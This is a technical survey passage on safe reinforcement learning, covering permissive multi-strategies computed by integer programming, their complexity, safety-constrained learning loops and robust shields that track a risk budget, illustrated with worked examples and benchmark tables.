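Dräger and colleagues find a sound multi-strategy with the lowest penalty by solving a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Good commercial software exists for solving such programs.

The program has a variable y(s, a) for each of the learner's actions, which is 1 if the multi-strategy allows the action and 0 if it forbids it. It also has a variable x(s) for each state, which stands for the worst-case expected cost from there on, over all compliant policies and all opponents. If ψ(s, a) is the penalty for forbidding action a in state s, the program for static penalties minimises

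Σ ψ(s, a) · (1 − y(s, a)).

The first constraint is that x(start) must be at most the limit. The second is that the y(s, a) in each of the learner's states must add up to at least 1, so that the learner always has an allowed action. A third constraint links the two kinds of variable:

x(s) ≥ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′) − M · (1 − y(s, a))

Here M is a constant larger than any cost that matters in the game. If the multi-strategy allows the action, the last term is zero, and x(s) must be at least the cost of taking the action and carrying on. If it forbids the action, the right-hand side drops by M and the constraint has no effect. The opponent's states have the same constraint without the last term, because the multi-strategy can't forbid the opponent's actions. Dräger and colleagues write the program for a minimum reward. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*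 (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) also gives the linking constraint for an upper limit.

For the robot, allowing east at the start gives the constraint x(start) ≥ 1 + 0.75 · x(start) + 0.25, so x(start) is at least 5. Allowing south gives x(start) ≥ 1 + 2.5. With a limit of 5, both variables can be 1, but with a limit of 4, the variable for east has to be 0.

If the learner must instead earn at least a certain reward, the inequality is reversed. For a state where the learner can wait forever without earning anything, it becomes x(s) ≤ x(s), which any number satisfies, so the program could assign that state a reward the learner never receives. Dräger and colleagues prevent this with extra variables that rank the states, so that every state with a positive value must lead towards an actual reward.

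For dynamic penalties, the program also tracks the expected penalty from each state onward, much as it tracks the cost, and minimises the expected penalty from the starting state. This penalty can be infinite if the learner can keep returning to a restricted state for ever.

The software finds a series of increasingly permissive multi-strategies, all sound, so a user can stop it early and lose only permissiveness. This matters for a system that has to recompute its allowed actions while it runs.

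### Drawing the allowed set at random

Dräger and colleagues also study randomised multi-strategies, which draw the allowed set at random each time the robot visits a state. For example, the multi-strategy might allow both directions at the start half the time, south alone 30% of the time and east alone 20% of the time. The robot picks an action from whichever set is drawn, so to comply, its policy must go east from the start with a probability from 0.2 to 0.7.

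Random sets can be more permissive because they can allow an action some of the time when allowing it always would break the limit. With a limit of 4 moves, a fixed set has to forbid east at the start. Suppose instead that the multi-strategy draws {south, east} with probability p and {south} otherwise. The worst robot goes east whenever it can, so its expected number of moves V satisfies

V = p · (1 + 0.75 · V + 0.25) + (1 − p) · 3.5.

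V is at most 4 as long as p is at most 2/3. East can therefore be available at two visits out of three, which reduces the penalty for forbidding it from 1 to 1/3. Randomising does not help a single policy under limits of this kind, but it helps here because the designer is trading cost against penalty.

With static penalties, there may be no best randomised multi-strategy. The proof uses a learner that has two actions, "wait" and "go", and must eventually go. Forbidding "wait" with a probability of 0.01 at each step is enough, because the learner will eventually have to go, and the penalty is 0.01. A probability of 0.001 also works and has a lower penalty. But if the multi-strategy never forbids "wait", the learner can wait forever. The penalty can therefore be arbitrarily close to 0 but cannot be 0. Wen and colleagues had the same problem with a robot that had to keep returning to certain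 cells.

This example does not work with dynamic penalties. If the multi-strategy forbids "wait" with probability ε, a learner that waits whenever it can stays for 1/ε steps on average and incurs a penalty of ε at each, so the expected total is 1 whatever the value of ε. Dräger and colleagues left open whether a best randomised multi-strategy always exists with dynamic penalties, and this still appears to be open. Fixed sets don't have this problem, because a finite game has only finitely many of them.

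The integer program cannot handle random sets directly, because it would have to multiply the unknown probability of a set by the unknown cost that follows. Dräger and colleagues therefore allow only probabilities that are multiples of 1/N for a whole number N. They then build a larger game in which chance makes the draw, and look for fixed sets in that game. The game stays small because no state needs more than two different sets, and about log₂ N extra chance outcomes per state are enough to produce every multiple of 1/N. For N = 10, four outcomes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 can be combined to give any number of tenths. The robot could then have east available with probability 0.6 instead of 2/3. Increasing N can bring the penalty as close to the lowest possible value as the user wants, but it also makes the program larger.

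### Why the best set is hard to find

It is NP-hard to decide whether some sound multi-strategy has a penalty below a given threshold. This holds for both fixed and random sets of allowed actions, and for both static and dynamic penalties. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and a fast general method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

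Dräger and colleagues prove this with the Knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some selection of items, each with a value and a weight, has a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most W. In the simplest version of the proof, the learner first moves to one of n states, one for each item, with equal probability. In each state, one action earns the item's value on average, and another lets the learner put off earning anything forever. Forbidding the second action guarantees the item's value but incurs a penalty equal to its weight. A multi-strategy that guarantees an expected reward of V/n with a penalty of at most W therefore exists exactly when the Knapsack problem has a solution.

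Deciding one state at a time does not work, as a small example shows. Suppose three items have values 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and weights 5, 4 and 3, and the total value must reach 0.9 with a total weight of at most 7. Starting with the most valuable item leads to a weight of at least 8, so the only solution is to take the other two.

For fixed sets, the problem is in NP, because a computer can quickly check a proposed multi-strategy. For random sets, Dräger and colleagues could show only that it is in PSPACE, which contains NP and covers the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly in a very long time. They also explained that a better bound would be hard to find because the problem can encode sums of square roots. In their construction, the learner has two successive chances to avoid earning a reward. To guarantee enough reward, the multi-strategy has to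 block the first with probability z₁ and the second with probability z₂ so that z₁ · z₂ is at least some number x. The penalty is z₁ + z₂, and the smallest possible sum is 2√x. With many such pairs, deciding whether the penalty can stay below a threshold requires deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given number. The sum and the number can be extremely close, and nobody has proved that a manageable number of digits is always enough to tell them apart.

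The upper bound has improved, but this obstacle remains. Elder's *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* (2026) still describes finding a fast method for comparing such sums as a longstanding open problem. According to *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026), it is not even known whether the comparison is in NP. A proof that the random-set problem is in NP would show that the comparison is in NP too.

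The improved bound comes from *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026), whose proof ChatGPT wrote almost entirely. OpenAI released a similar proof a week later. The paper shows that deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers is in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE built on counting the solutions of other problems. Dräger and colleagues obtained their PSPACE bound by translating the random-set problem into such a system, so the new bound applies to that problem too. The new bound has no immediate practical use, because it does not provide a faster way to compute the sets.

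### Solve times and penalties

Dräger and colleagues added their method to PRISM-games, a verification tool for stochastic games, and tested it on six kinds of system. For the largest version of each, the table shows how long the solver Gurobi took to find the best fixed sets and, for comparison, the time needed to compute a single policy that meets the requirement. The penalties use a different scale for each system, so they can be compared only between the two rows for home energy use.

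| System | States | Requirement | Lowest penalty | Time for one policy | Time for allowed sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services on cloud machines | 34,953 | Preferred placement with probability at least 0.999 | 0.01 (dynamic) | 0.10 s | 4.7 s |
| Data sources for a stock-market app | 23,137 | Expected response time at most 10,000 | 0.0013 (static) | 0.93 s | 47.6 s |
| Home energy use | 62,245 | Rule-breaking with probability at most 0.1 | 52 (static) | 5.6 s | 19.4 s |
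| Home energy use | 62,245 | Rule-breaking with probability at most 0.01 | 186 (static) | 0.04 s | 12.3 s |
| Futures investor | 21,593 | Expected profit at least 8.99 | 1 (static) | 2.2 s | 209 s |
| Team formation | 96,666 | Task completed with probability at least 0.9999 | 0.89 (dynamic) | 0.83 s | 3.8 s |
| Sensor network | 1,240 | Agreement with probability at least 0.9999 | 2 (static) | 0.05 s | 1.7 s |

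The investor faces a hostile market that can periodically ban it from investing. The required profit is 90% of the most that any policy can guarantee. Each forbidden action has a penalty of 1, and the best multi-strategy forbids only one, so the investor has to buy shares immediately but is unrestricted after that. In the home energy system, households gain by ignoring a rule that delays their consumption at busy times, and the multi-strategy restricts one household to keep this unlikely. Cutting the permitted probability from 10% to 1% raises the lowest penalty from 52 to 186. For the stock-market app, the multi-strategy always allows at least two data sources, in case one becomes unavailable.

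The number of states does not predict solve time well. The investor's game took more than fifty times as long to solve as the team's, although the team's has over four times as many states. Dräger and colleagues point out that each of the learner's actions adds a whole-number variable, and that these variables add the most to the solve time. Solve time also depends on the solver. CPLEX, another commercial solver, was faster than Gurobi on the app, but it needed about three minutes for the team and found no optimal solution for the investor within five minutes. It also sometimes reported a multi-strategy as optimal when a better one existed.

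The evidence for random sets is weaker. In a 49-state version of the app, random sets reduced the penalty from 1.01 to 0.903. This was the only system for which the solver found the best random sets within five minutes at every precision tested. The cloud model grew from 8,841 states to about 29,000 or more, and its penalty fell from 1 to about 0.91. For the sensor network, the penalty fell from 2 to 0.38 with probabilities in steps of 1/100, but only to 1.9 with steps of 1/200. Finer steps can't make the true optimum worse here, so the 1.9 is due to the time limit. The investor's penalty did not fall.

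All these guarantees depend on the model's probabilities being right. If an impeded move east from the start failed with probability 0.8 instead of 0.75, the robot would need five attempts on average, and the trip would take 6 moves, over the limit of 5. To address this, Huynh and colleagues use a robust MDP, in which each probability lies within a known interval. The linking constraint then has to hold for every combination of probabilities the intervals allow. Checking the extreme combinations is enough, but there may be very many. In a model of aircraft collision avoidance with 640 states, this approach needed 2.8 million constraints and took 145 seconds to solve. An equivalent formulation that does not list the combinations needed about 60,000 constraints and took 4.3 seconds.

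In states where the learner had a choice of actions, the multi-strategies that Huynh and colleagues computed allowed between 67% and almost 100% of the actions, while a single policy allows between 24% and 50%. Their largest model had 113,036 states, but the faster formulation solved it in 3.2 seconds because the model had hardly more actions than states, which left little to decide. A driving model with only 567 states but nearly three actions per state took at least 43 minutes.

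## Learning costs inside a set of allowed actions

A robot may have a model of how its surroundings behave but not know what its own movements cost. It may have to drive over a surface to learn how much fuel that takes, and it must avoid accidents while it learns. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) compute a multi-strategy of the kind Dräger and colleagues introduced, and let the robot learn its costs using only the actions the multi-strategy allows. Since the lowest-cost safe policy may use actions it excludes, they then compute another multi-strategy and the robot learns again.

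### A robot and a janitor

In the main example, a robot crosses a grid to the opposite corner while a janitor wanders around. At each step the robot either turns or moves one tile forward, using an amount of fuel that depends on the surface under it. The robot starts with a model of the grid, the effects of its actions and the probabilities of the janitor's moves. It also has a limit on the probability of ever colliding with the janitor, and lower and upper bounds on the fuel each action can use. It has to learn how much fuel its actions actually use.

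Fuel use takes the place of reward, and the robot tries to reach its goal with as little fuel as possible on average. The safety limit concerns only collisions, so a computer can check it before the robot moves. The limit applies to each run separately, so with the janitor experiment's limit of 0.1, a robot that learns over 1,000 runs may have up to 100 collisions on average.

The janitor moves at random, so the model is an MDP without an opponent. A janitor that picks one of four directions at random steps onto a particular neighbouring tile a quarter of the time, but a hostile one could do so every time. For the guarantee to cover a hostile janitor, the model would have to be a game, and some limits that are easy to meet against the random janitor would then be impossible to meet. Learning would change too, because ordinary Q-learning averages over the moves the janitor happened to make,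 while a cost guarantee must hold for the worst moves it could make. Junges and colleagues leave adversarial environments to future work.

### Actions that are safe only with the right partner

Choosing the allowed actions is difficult even without an opponent. Junges and colleagues show why with a small example, and Jansen's slides *Safety-constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2016) give the probabilities. At the start, action a leads to a second state with probability 0.6 and action b with probability 0.4. Otherwise the run ends safely. In the second state, action c leads to a bad state with probability 0.6 and action d with probability 0.4. The probability of reaching the bad state must not exceed 0.3.

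| | Then c | Then d |
|---|---|---|
| First a | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| First b | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Only a followed by c breaks the limit. Each of the four actions belongs to at least one safe policy, so a designer who allows every action used by some safe policy will allow all four. The robot can then take a and then c, and reach the bad state with probability 0.36.

Applying the limit afresh in the second state doesn't help, because even d has a risk of 0.4 there. A shield that allowed only actions with a risk of at most 0.3 in every state would leave the robot with no action, even if it had arrived there by following a safe policy.

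Comparing each action with the safest one in the same state takes less computation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) compute the risks of critical decisions and block the actions that are too risky. In their tests on Pac-Man and on service robots, learning with the shield took orders of magnitude fewer episodes. But Heck and colleagues point out that such shields do not guarantee any overall limit. The rule they describe allows an action if its risk, assuming careful play afterwards, is at most a chosen multiple of the lowest risk available. In the example, a has a risk of 0.24 against 0.16 for b, and c has 0.6 against 0.4 for d. Both ratios are 1.5, so the rule cannot allow just one of a and c. Any multiple of 1.5 or more allows both, which is unsafe, and any smaller multiple blocks both.

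The same problem arises in medicine. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, recommend several treatments for high blood pressure at each decision and let doctors and patients choose. Each alternative may be only slightly worse for a patient, but the losses add up if patients keep choosing alternatives. Song and Marrero therefore test all the recommendations together against the worst sequence of choices, whereas earlier work judged each alternative as if later treatments would follow a reference policy. Even under this test, they could offer alternatives to 93.6% of the roughly 32 million adults with more than one admissible treatment, at an expected loss of at most 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health.

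### Conflict sets and how fast they multiply

*Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) shows that solving one ordinary MDP is enough to test a given set of allowed actions. Describing all the safe policies at once is harder.

Junges and colleagues consider doing this with conflict sets. A conflict set is a set of actions that no safe policy can use together, and it is minimal if removing any one action makes it no longer a conflict set. In the example, {a, c} is the only minimal conflict set. (Their printed definition requires only that some unsafe policy use all the actions, which would make a on its own a conflict set, but their proof requires the stronger condition.) Given a complete list of minimal conflict sets, a deterministic policy, which fixes one action per state, is safe exactly when it doesn't contain any set on the list.

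The list can grow exponentially with the number of states. The proof uses a chain of n states, with n even, that ends in a bad state. In each state of the chain, a careful action moves the robot forward with probability one half and otherwise ends the run safely, while a bold action always moves it forward. The probability of reaching the bad state must be at most (1/2)^(n/2 + 1), so the robot must take the careful action in at least n/2 + 1 states and can take the bold action in at most n/2 − 1. Any n/2 bold actions therefore form a minimal conflict set. A chain of 4 states has 6 such sets, a chain of 20 has 184,756, and a chain of 40 has about 138 billion.

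### Forbidding more, or remembering more

One way to avoid the list is to forbid more than necessary. In the first example, forbidding c lets the robot choose between a and b, and forbidding a lets it choose between c and d. Either way it loses one of the three safe policies. The loss can be larger in a chain. With four states, five deterministic policies are safe: one that is always careful and four that are each bold in a single state. A set of allowed actions that offers any choice contains only two of them.

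A set can also limit how often the robot takes an action. If the robot takes c at most half the time, the second state has a risk of at most 0.5, and the overall risk is at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 even if the robot takes a first. But this limit still excludes the safe policy that takes b and then always c.

Alternatively, the robot can use memory. If it remembers its first action, c can be available after b but not after a, and all three safe policies remain allowed. In the chain, the robot only has to count its bold actions, so a counter that goes up to n/2 − 1 can replace billions of conflict sets. This makes the model larger, because it needs a separate copy of each state for everything the robot might remember. A shield can keep this memory as a budget, as the construction for unknown probabilities does. Memory does not resolve every conflict, since Heck and colleagues' five-state model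 has two conflicting actions that never occur in the same run.

How much memory helps a shield depends on the task. Heck and colleagues built shields with and without memory by adding choices from an agent's recorded behaviour one at a time, keeping each only if the shield remained safe. In a drone-delivery model with a limit of 0.2, the shield with memory allowed 66% of the choices of an agent that ignored safety, and the memoryless shield allowed 24%. In a power-management model with the same limit, the shield with memory allowed 91% and the memoryless shield 92%. A memoryless shield needs less data because it allows the same choices in a state regardless of the history that led there.

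### Solve, learn, exclude, repeat

Junges and colleagues use memoryless sets and forbid more than necessary, but make up for this by trying one set after another. Their loop has four steps:

1. Compute a set of allowed actions in which every policy keeps the risk within the limit.
2. Let the robot learn the cheapest policy in that set, and record the actual cost of every action it tries.
3. Compute a lower bound on the cost of any policy, using recorded costs where they exist and the known lower bounds elsewhere.
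4. Stop if the best policy so far is cheap enough or matches the lower bound. Otherwise exclude the policy just learned and return to step 1.

Junges and colleagues use Z3 for step 1. Z3 is a solver that looks for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic constraints. The constraints closely resemble those of Dräger and colleagues' integer program, with the probability of reaching a bad state in place of the expected cost. At the time, Z3 could not search for the most permissive set, so the program adds actions one by one until it cannot add another safely. The result depends on the order, so in the example, a program that starts with b and d forbids whichever of a and c it tries second. An integer program could maximise the number of allowed actions directly, but Junges and colleagues wanted a solver that could accept new constraints without starting again.

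In step 2 the robot uses Q-learning. It starts with estimates that are too optimistic, so that actions it has not tried look attractive.

The lower bound in step 3 leaves out the safety limit. An untried action cannot cost less than its known lower bound, and removing the safety limit can only make more policies available, so no safe policy can cost less than this bound. The best safe policy found so far gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, that policy is optimal and the robot need not try the remaining sets. Otherwise, the loop can still be stopped when the gap is small enough.

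To exclude a policy in step 4, the program adds a constraint that the next set must forbid at least one of the policy's actions. Suppose the first set in the example allows a, b and d, and the robot finds that b followed by d has the lowest cost. The next set must then forbid b or d. It may contain only b followed by c, which the robot has not tried, or only a followed by d, which the first set already covered. The loop can skip a policy already known to have a higher cost than the best so far. Even if it skips nothing, no safe sets remain after three rounds.

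The robot should change sets only between runs. If it took action a under a set that forbids c and then switched to one that forbids a, it could take c, making the run unsafe even though each set is safe. Heck and colleagues prove similarly that their own safe shields can allow an unsafe policy if extended after every step, but not if extended between runs.

### Close bounds for some tasks and not others

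Junges and colleagues tested the loop on the janitor and two other tasks. In one, a machine such as a sawmill has to follow a straight line without drifting beyond a set distance, and higher speeds make it more likely to drift. In the other, an explorer crosses a grid and must not travel too far without getting a message through on one of two unreliable channels, which use a lot of energy.

The table shows the lower and upper bounds on the cost after the first set and the last reported set. The robot does not know the lowest safe cost in advance.

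| Task | States | Risk limit | Lowest safe cost | Bounds after one set | Last reported bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 625 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 84 to 88.6 | 84 to 88.6 (2 sets) |
| Line, shorter | 455 | 0.01 | 716.0 | 715.4 to 717.1 | 715.9 to 716.5 (13 sets) |
| Line, longer | 625 | 0.12 | 966.0 | 964.8 to 968.2 | 965.6 to 966.7 (8 sets) |
| Explorer, smaller | 823 | 0.08 | 54.5 | 0.3 to 113.3 | 0.3 to 57.3 (3 sets) |
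| Explorer, larger | 1,495 | 0.12 | 72.9 | 0.42 to 163.1 | 0.42 to 78.2 (7 sets) |

The janitor robot found the best safe policy in its first set of allowed actions, but the bounds were about 5% apart, too far to prove this, and a second set did not bring them closer. For the line, the bounds were within about half a percent of each other from the start. The explorer improved greatly from set to set and ended 5% and 7% above the lowest safe cost. Its lower bound was useless because it ignores safety and so includes an unsafe explorer that never sends a message and uses hardly any energy. Junges and colleagues suggest computing the bound over safe policies only, with methods that handle a risk limit and a cost together.

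Computing the sets was slow for such small models. The computation times total 2,578 for two janitor sets and 1,319 for seven sets in the larger explorer model. The paper gives no unit, but these are presumably seconds, which would make the janitor's total 43 minutes. The paper also doesn't report how many runs the robot needed to learn the costs, so the results don't show how practical the learning is.

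The experiments also showed a weakness in measuring permissiveness by the number of allowed actions. Sets with a high count often confined the robot to a few states, because the solver could allow every action in the states the robot never reached. Jansen gives the example of a mouse looking for cheese, where a set that allows everything except reaching the cheese counts as very permissive. Junges and colleagues conclude that a measure of permissiveness should count only reachable states, but trying to steer the solver towards sets that are permissive in this sense slowed it drastically.

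### When the result is optimal

Junges and colleagues prove that the loop finds the safe policy with the lowest cost if it runs until the bounds meet or no safe set remains, and if the robot learns long enough in each set to find the lowest-cost policy there. In the worst case, the loop goes through every safe policy one by one. Stopping early still leaves a safe policy, though its cost may be high.

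"Cheapest" here means cheapest among deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. A randomised policy can cost less. If a and c each save fuel in the example, the best policy might take a and then choose c or d with equal probability, which has a risk of exactly 0.3. Junges and colleagues sketch an extension to randomised policies, but its constraints are no longer linear.

When costs are known, allowing randomisation makes the problem easier. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, notes that linear programming efficiently finds the best randomised policy under a limit on expected cost, while finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard. McMahan still argues for deterministic policies because they are predictable, whereas a randomised policy could make a self-driving car change lanes at random. The paper gives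 an efficient algorithm that comes as close to the best deterministic policy as the user wants.

Ignoring the past can cause a much larger loss. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) studies how to maximise a robot's probability of reaching a goal while limiting its risk of reaching a bad state. In the paper's example, the robot can wait or try, and each try has a 10% chance of ending the run, either at the goal or in the bad state. Suppose one in ten of those endings is bad, and the risk limit is 0.09. A policy that tries with the same positive probability at every step will eventually reach one of the two endings, so its risk is 0.1. The only safe policy with a constant probability of trying is therefore one that never tries, and it never reaches the goal. A robot that decides once, at the start, to keep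 trying with probability 0.9 and otherwise to wait forever has a risk of 0.09 and reaches the goal with probability 0.81. Omidi and colleagues prove that this difference in the probability of reaching the goal can be arbitrarily close to 1.

Safety and optimality again depend on the model's probabilities being right, and allowing for errors in them can rule out actions that would otherwise be allowed. In an example from Huynh and colleagues, a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65 and can travel at a fast or a medium speed. Both speeds are allowed at the start if the transition probabilities are known to within 0.05, but only the fast speed is allowed if they are known only to within 0.1.

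## A shield for an environment whose probabilities are unknown

When the limit is above zero, the guarantees described so far require knowing the transition probabilities, or at least ranges that contain them, beforehand. In *Robust Shielding*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate these ranges from samples of each action's outcomes and let an opponent pick the worst probabilities within them. Their shield is also less restrictive than a fixed set of allowed actions, because the learner tracks its remaining risk budget.

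### Why the learner has to carry a budget

A shield that compares every action with the same limit at every step does not bound the total risk, as Könighofer and colleagues' four-step example showed. Brorholt still uses such a shield because it is easier to compute, and acknowledges that it ignores the risk the learner has already taken.

Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the obvious remedy, subtracting each cost from the limit as it arises, works if neither the environment nor the policy involves chance. Otherwise it can fail. Suppose the limit is 1, and an action costs nothing now but leads with equal probability to one of two states. The lowest expected future cost is 2 in the first state and 0 in the second. The average is 1, so the action is in the safe action set. The learner has incurred no cost yet, so its limit is still 1 when it arrives in either state. In the first state it cannot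 avoid an expected cost of 2. In the second it may incur a cost of 1, which brings the expected total to 1.5, above the original limit.

Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget differently. If the learner takes action a in state s with budget d and arrives in s′, its new budget is

V(s′) + d − Q(s, a).

The budget for each next state is the amount required from there, V(s′), plus whatever the action left unused. With discounting, the unused part grows by a factor of 1/γ. In the example nothing is left over, so the budgets are 2 and 0 and the expected total is 1. With an initial budget of 1.4, the next budgets would be 2.4 and 0.4. The present cost plus the average of V(s′) is Q(s, a), so the present cost plus the average new budget always equals d. Brahmanage and Kumar use this to prove that every policy inside their sets keeps its expected cost within the limit.

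Their sets exclude some safe policies, because every next state gets the same surplus. A learner with a budget of 1.4 might earn more reward by allowing a cost of 0.8 in the low-cost state and the minimum of 2 in the high-cost one. Those costs also average 1.4, but the update allows only 0.4 in the low-cost state. The loss in reward was small in a grid world where Brahmanage and Kumar could compute the best policy exactly. Their method met the cost limit whenever any policy could, and the gap in reward closed as the robot's movements became more reliable.

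*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly simple subtraction can go wrong. Its method, CAPS, learns two policies from recorded data, one that maximises reward and one that minimises cost. At each step, each policy proposes an action, and CAPS discards any action for which the cost so far plus the lowest expected future cost exceeds the limit. Of the remaining actions, it takes the one with the higher estimated reward. If none remains, it takes the proposed action with the lower expected cost.

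If the limit is attainable and the cost estimates are exact, the expected total cost under CAPS is at most the limit plus T · ε. T is the number of steps, and ε is the largest difference in lowest expected future cost between two states that the same action can lead to. If each action can lead to only one state, ε is 0 and the limit holds. In the example above, ε is 2. A rare but very costly outcome can make ε large while adding little to the expected cost. For example, an action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a cost of 1,000, and otherwise to no cost, adds 1 to the expected cost but makes ε 1,000.

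In practice, CAPS does better than this bound suggests. It met its cost limits in 34 of 38 benchmark tasks, while the next best method met them in 19. With the tightest limits tested, CAPS met them in 18.

### A budget for every possible next state

Neither of these methods has an opponent. Against one, the learner picks an action a and, at the same time, a budget d(s′) for each state s′ that might come next. Its choice must meet two conditions:

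- **Enough for each state:** d(s′) ≥ V(s′), so no budget is below the state's worst-case cost-to-go.
- **Not too much overall:** max over b of [ c(s, a, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · d(s′) ] ≤ d, so the present cost plus the expected next budget stays within the present budget d, whatever the opponent does.

A learner that always follows this rule keeps its expected total cost within its initial budget against every opponent. The proof shows by induction on n that the expected cost over the next n steps is at most the current budget. This is true for n = 0, because there is no cost and budgets are never negative. Suppose it is true for n − 1 steps. If the opponent answers with b, the learner incurs cost c(s, a, b) and arrives in some state s′ with budget d(s′). Its expected cost over the following n − 1 steps is at most d(s′). The expected cost over all n steps is therefore at most the expression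 in square brackets, which is at most d. This holds for every n, and costs are never negative, so the bound also holds for the total cost.

Because each next state s′ must receive a budget of at least V(s′), the learner always has an allowed action. If its budget in state s is at least V(s), it can take the action with the lowest worst-case cost and give each next state exactly V(s′), which meets both conditions.

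The proof does not require the learner to stick to one policy, so a half-trained learner can change its behaviour in the middle of a run. The opponent may remember the whole history and know all the budgets. If the learner can see that the opponent did not make the worst move for the learner, it could raise its later budgets, which is how a safe poker player takes advantage of mistakes.

Choosing budgets in advance also avoids the difficulty in Heck and colleagues' five-state model, where the limit is one half and a safe learner may take the disastrous action in one of two equally likely states but not in both. The learner can give one state a budget of 1 and the other 0, or give each one half, but it cannot give both a budget of 1.

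### The rule applied to the risk of a violation

The shield in *Robust Shielding* is this rule with a cost of 1 for entering a bad state and no other costs. A budget is then the probability of a violation that the learner may still risk. Since a bad state has a worst-case cost of 1, its budget has to be 1, and the shield needs no separate term for the present cost. Over the probabilities μ that the ranges allow, the condition on the total becomes

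max over μ of Σ μ(s′) · d(s′) ≤ d.

The learner may also mix actions, each with its own budgets for the next states. The average of the actions' worst-case totals must then be at most d.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall introduced the idea of choosing the next budgets in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They assume the probabilities are known. They call the budget a "safety level" and add it to the state, so any standard learning algorithm can train on the enlarged model.

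Both shields replace V with an upper bound, β, so that stopping the computation early cannot produce an underestimate of the risk. Applying the recursion for V once more must not raise β anywhere. This condition guarantees that a learner whose budget is at least β always has a permitted choice.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall tested the 2025 shield on six small tasks with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded learner, which used PPO, stayed within the limit throughout training. It learned only slightly more slowly than an unshielded learner in most tasks, except for two grid worlds where it had to get past a field of lava. There, the unshielded learner immediately took the direct route, which was too risky, while the shielded learner needed much longer to find a safe route. Two well-known methods for learning under constraints, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, seemed to learn the limits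 but earned much less reward in every task.

### An action whose risk lies in a range

Suppose a learner has a risk budget of 0.10 and an action leads to one of two states. In the risky state, even careful play has a worst-case risk of 0.30, while in the other the learner can avoid all risk. The data show only that the chance of reaching the risky state is between 0.05 and 0.20.

The learner gives the risky state a budget of 0.30, the least it may. The opponent makes the expected next budget as large as possible by setting the chance of the risky state to 0.20. The budget x for the other state must therefore satisfy

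0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 · x ≤ 0.10,

which allows x to be at most 0.05.

A shield that relied on a single estimate of 0.10 would calculate 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 · x ≤ 0.10 and allow x to be at most about 0.078. If the true chance is 0.20 and the learner uses its budgets in full, the total risk is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.078, or about 0.122. This exceeds the limit of 0.10 by more than a fifth, even though the learner followed all the shield's instructions.

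The robust shield is more cautious than necessary when the estimate is right. If the true chance is 0.10, the learner's total risk is at most 0.03 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.075, so at least a quarter of the budget goes unused. A narrower range would leave less of it unused. A range that extends above one third would rule out the action, because the risk from the risky state alone could then exceed the budget of 0.10.

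### From samples to ranges

To get the ranges, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator to try each action in each state N times and count how often each next state follows. For each next state's probability, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval from 1934. Its upper end is the probability that would give a τ/2 chance of a count no higher than the one observed, and its lower end is the probability that would give a τ/2 chance of a count no lower. The chance that the interval misses the true probability is at most τ.

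In the example, suppose one sample in ten leads to the risky state. With τ = 0.05, the ranges and the resulting budgets for the other state are:

| Samples | Range for the chance of the risky state | Budget for the other state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 to 0.445 | None: the shield forbids the action |
| 100 | 0.049 to 0.176 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 0.082 to 0.120 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.094 to 0.106 | 0.076 |

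A shield needs all its ranges to be right at once. If there are ψ possible transitions, the chance that at least one range is wrong is at most ψ · τ, so an overall confidence of 95% requires τ = 0.05/ψ. One of the Pacman models below has 4,624 states. If any state might follow any other, ψ is roughly 100 million. Each range is then about three times as wide as with τ = 0.05, and narrowing it to the same width takes about ten times as many samples.

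Counting samples cannot prove that a transition never happens. If a state never follows an action in 1,000 samples, the range for its probability with τ = 0.05 still goes from 0 to about 0.004. An opponent that could send the learner to disaster with probability 0.004 at every step would almost certainly do so within 1,000 steps, and no shield could prevent it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows either the transition graph (which states can follow each action, but not how likely they are) or a minimum probability for every transition that can occur. If the minimum is 0.05 and the lower ends of the probability ranges for the observed next states add up to more than 0.95, no other next state is possible. For an action that always has the same result, reaching that total takes 72 samples with τ = 0.05, and about 430 with the much smaller τ required for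 the Pacman model.

### Soundness and near-optimality

If all the ranges contain the true probabilities, the real environment is one of the opponents that the proof covers. Every policy that follows the shield then keeps its true risk within the limit, both during training and afterwards. With 95% confidence in the ranges, this guarantee has up to a 5% chance of failing, and a wrong range would affect every run. If the limit is 5%, the chance of a violation in any one run, including the uncertainty about the ranges, could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 9.8%.

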